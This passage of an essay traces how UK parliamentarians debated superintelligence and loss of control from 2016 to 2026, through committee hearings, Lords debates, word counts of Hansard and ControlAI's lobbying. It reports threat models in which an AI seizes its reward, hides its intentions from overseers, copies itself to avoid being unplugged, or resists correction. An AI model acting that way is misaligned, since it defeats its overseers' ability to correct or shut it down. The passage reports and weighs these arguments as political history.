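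They nevertheless concluded that the group produced a major policy success for roughly every £35,000. They counted the Lords committee on extreme risks among these successes, though Rees has a better claim to credit for it. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, more plausibly says that the group supported Rees in calling for the committee. Most of the other achievements it lists also appear in the group's own account, so it is not much of an independent check.

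The group's survey of its contacts outside Parliament is even weaker evidence. All respondents agreed that the group had helped their work, and 64% said it had made them more aware of catastrophic risks. Brian and Hilton did not report the number of respondents, but nearly all the percentages are consistent with 11.

They also published their failures. They met 59% of their targets, short of their aim of 80%, and rated their influence on a United Nations report about future generations as negligible. This candour makes the factual parts of their account easier to trust than the percentages of credit.

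Founders Pledge listed what the group would do with more money, including research and events on large language models, the security of AI systems and autonomous weapons. The list also includes work prompted by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the group was still treating risks from AI mainly as a future project in 2022 or later.

### Stuart Russell's lecture

The Lord Speaker, who presides over the House of Lords, hosts occasional lectures for members of both Houses and their staff. On 18 October 2022, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had joined Stephen Hawking in warning about AI in 2014, gave a lecture titled "AI: Promise and Peril". UK Parliament's *Lord Speaker's Events* lists it among Lord McFall's engagements as Lord Speaker.

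Russell previewed his remarks in PoliticsHome's *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*. He planned to cover present concerns, such as bias, disinformation and autonomous weapons, on which he accused the British government of having "hemmed and hawed". He would then discuss what might happen if AI research succeeded.

He began his explanation of success with what he called the standard model. Researchers in the 1950s considered people intelligent to the extent that their actions could be expected to achieve their objectives. They applied the same idea to machines, except that people supply the objective. For example, a self-driving car combines an instruction to go to Heathrow with fixed aims, such as saving time and keeping everyone safe.

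The car pursues only the aims it has, so if its makers forgot about safety, a more capable car would find faster and more dangerous ways to reach the airport. People can correct a car by stopping it and rewriting its instructions. Russell had argued in *Human Compatible* (2019), much as Bostrom had, that a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to prevent people from doing this. Russell's version suits legislators, who are familiar with laws that have unintended effects.

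Russell thought that general-purpose machines would inevitably far exceed people in many areas because of their advantages in speed, memory and communication. He wrote that nobody knew how to keep power "forever, over machines more powerful than ourselves", or how long there was to find out. Even with a solution, governments would have to make sure that nobody used an unsafe system, which might require rebuilding the security of the whole digital world. He also wrote that governments needed to plan for vast wealth and vast disruption to jobs, and that retraining everyone as a data scientist would not work because the world needs only a few million of them.

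It is uncertain how much of this the audience heard or what they thought of it. The summary in UK Parliament's *Lord Speaker's Lectures* covers productivity, disinformation and the need for laws against harmful uses, but not loss of control or the audience's reaction. Hansard does not cover these lectures because they are not proceedings of either House. Members also had other concerns that week, as Liz Truss resigned as prime minister two days after the lecture.

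The invitation shows that Lord McFall thought Russell worth hearing, but not whether other members agreed with him. Earlier that year, the Paralympian Baroness Grey-Thompson had spoken in the series about women in sport, and Jonathan Powell about why governments should talk to terrorists. Rees had lectured in 2019 on technology and environmental pressures in 2050 and beyond.

McFall took up the concern publicly the following year. In *The House of Lords is ideally placed to answer the challenges posed*, published by PoliticsHome, he listed several questions about AI and said the most chilling was how to align the goals of "superintelligent computers" with human values. He recalled inviting Russell, but he was writing after the launch of ChatGPT and an open letter from technologists calling for a six-month pause. He wrote that AI "flew under the radar" for years until then.

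## How often the subject came up, before and after 2023

Researchers have counted how often members of Parliament mentioned AI, but nobody seems to have published yearly totals for "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "existential risk" in Hansard for either House. The best substitute is the share of speakers who raised the subject when the Lords debated AI.

### What the word counts show

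*Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a University of Helsinki blog post by the researcher Ajda Pretnar Žagar, has the most useful count of speeches mentioning AI itself. Pretnar Žagar found 1,025 British parliamentary speeches from 2015 to July 2022 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Only four dated from 2015, but more than 250 were from 2018, the year of the Lords committee's report and a £1 billion government deal with the AI industry. Members therefore talked about AI a good deal before 2023, though mostly as something for hospitals and companies to use, so Lord McFall's recollection that it "flew under the radar" until then is only half right.

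Pretnar Žagar set the software to sort the sentences about AI into four topics, which turned out to be health care, data protection, industry and Brexit. A subject as small as superintelligence had little chance of being one of them.

Nine speakers raised the subject of machines beyond human level or control in the Lords debates of April 2016, November 2018 and May 2022. As a rough estimate, that is just under 1% of a total of 1,025 speeches. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since nobody has read the other thousand or so speeches for this purpose.

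Pretnar Žagar then collected 501 more speeches, from December 2022 to April 2024, and found a new topic, the risks of AI. This fits the idea that Parliament's interests changed in 2023, but the later speeches all came from debates with AI in the title, whereas the earlier ones included passing mentions in debates on other subjects. The new topic also covers AI risks of every kind, not only catastrophic ones.

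*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of substantive speech in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of that debate connected to work rose from 18% to about 34%. An increase in debate about AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean an increase in debate about catastrophic risk.

Totals also depend on small choices of method. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the McKinsey Global Institute searched Hansard for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not for their abbreviations, so a member who said only "AI" was not counted. A member who said "artificial intelligence" five times in one speech counted once, but one who said it again after an interruption counted twice.

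A search for "superintelligence" would do worse, missing Lord Rees's 2016 remark about a machine that might "go rogue" and Lord Reid's 2018 warning about machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence. It might also miss a minister who used the word in July 2023, because Hansard printed it with a hyphen. In a debate about superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, four of the 11 speakers, including the minister, never said "superintelligence" or "superintelligent". Two of them used "ASI" instead.

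Searches also pick up remarks that have little to do with the danger. A search for "artificial general intelligence" would return Lord Londesborough's joke in July 2023 that "Peerbots" might replace members of the House at lower running costs. "Existential" would return a speech that day in which Lord Holmes used the word to mean important. "Existential risk" would return speeches about climate change, which Lord Browne compared with AI in the same debate. A person has to read each result, so searching saves little work over reading the debates.

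The table counts all speakers, including ministers, people who called AI an existential risk without explaining how, and people who raised the danger only to doubt it.

| Lords debate | Subject | Speakers | Raised the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2016 | Technology and jobs | 13 | 2 (15%) |
| November 2018 | The AI committee's report | 22 | 6 (27%) |
| May 2022 | The follow-up to that report | 10 | 1 (10%) |
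| July 2023 | Advanced AI and its risks | 28 | 13 (46%) |
| 8 January 2026 | Keeping advanced AI safe and controllable | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| 29 January 2026 | A moratorium on superintelligent AI | 11 | 11 (100%) |

The rise is real but smaller than it looks, because the later debates were increasingly about the danger itself. In the last one, anyone who addressed the question had to mention superintelligence in some form. The fairest comparison is between the House's long, general debates on AI in 2018 and 2023, and there the share rose from about a quarter to nearly half.

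### The science committee's hearing of January 2023

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the first hearing, on 25 January 2023, ChatGPT was famous, and the chair, Greg Clark, began by reading out three questions it had written for the inquiry. They were about ethics, jobs, and balancing innovation against harm.

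The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, both from Oxford. Osborne had told the committee in 2016 that general-purpose AI was a very distant prospect. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Cohen what superhuman AI was and what risks AI posed. Cohen replied that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and used an analogy to explain why.

Developers train some AI systems with a signal that rewards good results, much as people train dogs with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to obey, and a bear would take the treats by force. Cohen argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would likewise seize control of its own reward, then use all the energy it could get to keep that control, leaving none for people.

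Crouch took this to mean that nothing could be done. Cohen said that something could, and Crouch replied, "Thank goodness." Cohen wanted to ban only systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, so systems that just make predictions or imitate people could remain legal. This proposal was more specific than any the committee had heard in 2016. It has since become harder to apply, because developers now train language models, which began as predictors of text, to plan and carry out long tasks.

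Aaron Bell, a Conservative, compared the argument to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen said academics had looked closely at both worries, and had found nothing in the CERN one but were still concerned about AI. Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired the all-party group on AI, asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen said a clever machine would avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might copy itself to another computer first. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and changed the subject.

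Osborne agreed with everything Cohen had said about the danger and called the bleak scenario realistic, since AI might threaten people as people had threatened the dodo. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), Osborne thought AI might match or far surpass people this century, though not immediately. Osborne also said that large language models had massively exceeded expectations, and worried that competition was making companies careless. Osborne is the clearest case of a witness who became more worried between the two inquiries.

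The MPs had changed less. Four of the nine present (Crouch, Bell, Metcalfe and Katherine Fletcher) raised the possibility of machines surpassing humans or escaping their control, compared with five of eight in May 2016, or three on a stricter count. But they spent less time on films, and Crouch and Bell asked their questions without apologising. After the panel, Fletcher told the next witnesses that "apocalyptic things" needed proper regulation but that Britain should embrace the opportunity. No minister gave evidence that day, so the government did not reply.

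In a Commons debate on data protection that year, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. He used it to argue that companies should have to show that their systems are safe, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

### The Lords debate of July 2023

On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher and engineer, moved that the Lords take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. Twenty-seven peers and a minister spoke, according to Parallel Parliament (2023). Twelve of the peers raised superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

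Ravensdale compared the arrival of a superintelligence to Cortés's arrival in the Aztec empire, and argued that governments should spend money on unlikely AI catastrophes, as they do on unlikely climate catastrophes. Lord Fairfax, who in 2016 had thought AI was a subject for debate in 30 years' time, now gave a five-minute speech almost entirely about human extinction. He said that anyone who talked like this 40 years earlier was called a fruitcake, and he attributed the change to ten years of progress in machine learning.

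Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, said it was inevitable that we would reach the "technological singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. He had read about the idea while deputy leader and said that it helped him get through meetings of the Shadow Cabinet. At least one senior politician had evidently been thinking about runaway technology years before 2023, even if little of that thinking was recorded in Hansard.

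Four of the 12 were doubtful. Baroness Stowell, whose committee was starting an inquiry into large language models, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract people from current risks. Lord Giddens did not fully agree that AI was an existential threat, because science depends on social institutions that machines cannot simply replace. Lord St John of Bletso saw no existential threat as long as AI remained narrow.

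The fourth was Rees, who said that talk of human extinction "may be scaremongering". He said he was less worried about a takeover by superintelligence than about people depending on networks that might fail and bring down power, satellite navigation or the internet. This was consistent with his caution in 2018, but it meant he was playing down the danger he had described in 2016 just as the House was taking it up.

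Rees, Giddens, Fairfax and Browne were the four of the 12 who had raised the subject in the earlier debates. Fairfax thanked "a brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge" for help. This was the only outside support that any of the 12 declared specifically on catastrophic risk. Browne mentioned briefings that everyone had received, but he was talking about the use of AI in policing and justice.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the government needed to consider carefully some risks that were hard to measure, including the possibility of superintelligence "putting humanity in danger". Ministers had not mentioned superintelligence in their replies in 2016, 2018 or 2022. Camrose said new central teams would monitor AI risks, "including existential risks". He did not promise a law, but pointed to £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models and to an international AI safety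 summit planned for that autumn.

UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), a summary published the day after the debate, quotes Ravensdale on the importance of AI, Londesborough on economic growth and Camrose on regulation, but leaves out superintelligence and extinction.

### January 2026

By early 2026 superintelligence had become a topic for debate in its own right. The Lords debated it or closely related subjects on 8 and 29 January, and took oral questions about it on 26 January and 3 February.

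On 8 January Fairfax asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", given the MI5 head's warning about systems that might evade human control. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), ten of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister raised AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Lord Goldsmith suggested controlling access to advanced chips and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms like those in nuclear power stations.

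Two of the ten took a different view. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party thought there was a lot of hype about AGI and was more concerned that people would rely on AI during power cuts. Baroness Kidron accepted the danger of runaway machines but expected control to be lost earlier and less dramatically, as the state came to depend on foreign systems it could not inspect or give up.

Lord Leong replied that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030 and that the government was preparing for rapid progress. He said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and cited up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, but he accepted none of Fairfax's three requests. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether regulating only the use of AI gave developers "a free pass", Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

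Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. All ten peers who spoke treated superintelligence as a serious policy subject, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), but they disagreed about the moratorium. Hunt, Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Baroness Foster and Clement-Jones supported either a moratorium or a ban until scientists knew how to build such systems safely. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president.

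The other four were against it or thought it would not work. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it unenforceable and supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consult on whether to make safety testing compulsory. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would fail, and wanted regulation and co-operation with other countries. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first. He argued that it needed far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and would be easier to hide, whereas Goldsmith had argued that governments could intervene because chips were scarce and data centres were huge.

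In her reply, Baroness Lloyd discussed the AI Security Institute, existing regulators and £500 million for British AI companies. She said one of the institute's priorities was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control, but did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium.

Ministers' statements that winter were not quite consistent. On 26 January Lloyd told the House that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Parallel Parliament. On 3 February Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

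Twenty peers other than ministers spoke in the two January debates, and only one of them, Fairfax, had clearly raised the subject in the debates of 2016 to 2022. Rees, Reid, Browne and the Earl of Erroll, who had taken the danger most seriously in those years, did not speak in either January debate.

The speakers also acknowledged help from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Fairfax thanked it for help preparing his speech, Baroness Ritchie for briefings, and Hunt and Foster for its support. Some of the speakers' arguments were much the same. Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both quoted the head of the AI company Anthropic as saying that people understood perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, and Foster and Clement-Jones both said that developers "grow" AI rather than build it. They may have taken these points from the same briefing or from one another.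 Foster saw two debates in a month as a sign of growing concern, but they also reflected ControlAI's work, since it had helped both opening speakers.

MPs were slower to hold debates of this kind. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

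### New events or earlier groundwork

The simplest explanation for the change is that events prompted parliamentarians to raise the subject. Eleven speakers in July 2023 named ChatGPT, and three named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had begun warning that it might threaten humanity. The best evidence comes from peers who spoke on AI both before and after the change. Clement-Jones, St John and Lord Bilimoria all spoke in May 2022 without mentioning the danger. In July 2023 all three raised it, though St John did so to disagree. Bilimoria called the existential risk "frightening, to say the least".

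The public warnings of 2023 probably did more than ChatGPT alone to bring the subject up in Parliament. ChatGPT was already out in January 2023, but only Clement-Jones mentioned AGI in that month's debate on extreme risks. The open letter calling for a pause came out in March, and scientists and company heads issued a joint statement on the risk of extinction in May. Peers cited both in July. The comparison between January and July is rough, because the January debate covered disasters of every kind.

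There is less evidence that speeches and meetings before 2023 prepared the House for the later debates. If they had, the peers most involved in them should have led those debates, but only Fairfax did. Nobody in July 2023 mentioned Rees's research centre, though Fairfax quoted Nick Bostrom.

The earlier work had an indirect effect, because some of the "events" came from the same circle. The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter, had joined the Oxford and Cambridge centres in sending evidence to MPs in 2016. Harding's commission of January 2026 also resembled the one those centres had wanted, but she may have thought of it independently, since Warnock's inquiry is the standard British precedent.

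ControlAI's campaign accounts for the debates of 2026 better than either of these explanations. It began approaching British politicians in December 2024, with about three staff and no parliamentary contacts, according to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, whose co-authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed its statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Of these, 93 were MPs or peers and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Berger was leading the campaign.

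The post gives ControlAI too much credit for starting from nothing, since a dozen peers had raised the subject in one afternoon in 2023. It also counts at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with the industry or its supporters over 15 months, compared with about one with ControlAI. This may partly explain why ministers' answers changed less than members' speeches.

The 93 signatories at Westminster were about 6% of all MPs and peers. The all-party group for future generations had more members in 2021, with 108, but they could join without taking a view on AI, whereas the 93 had signed a public statement about superintelligence.
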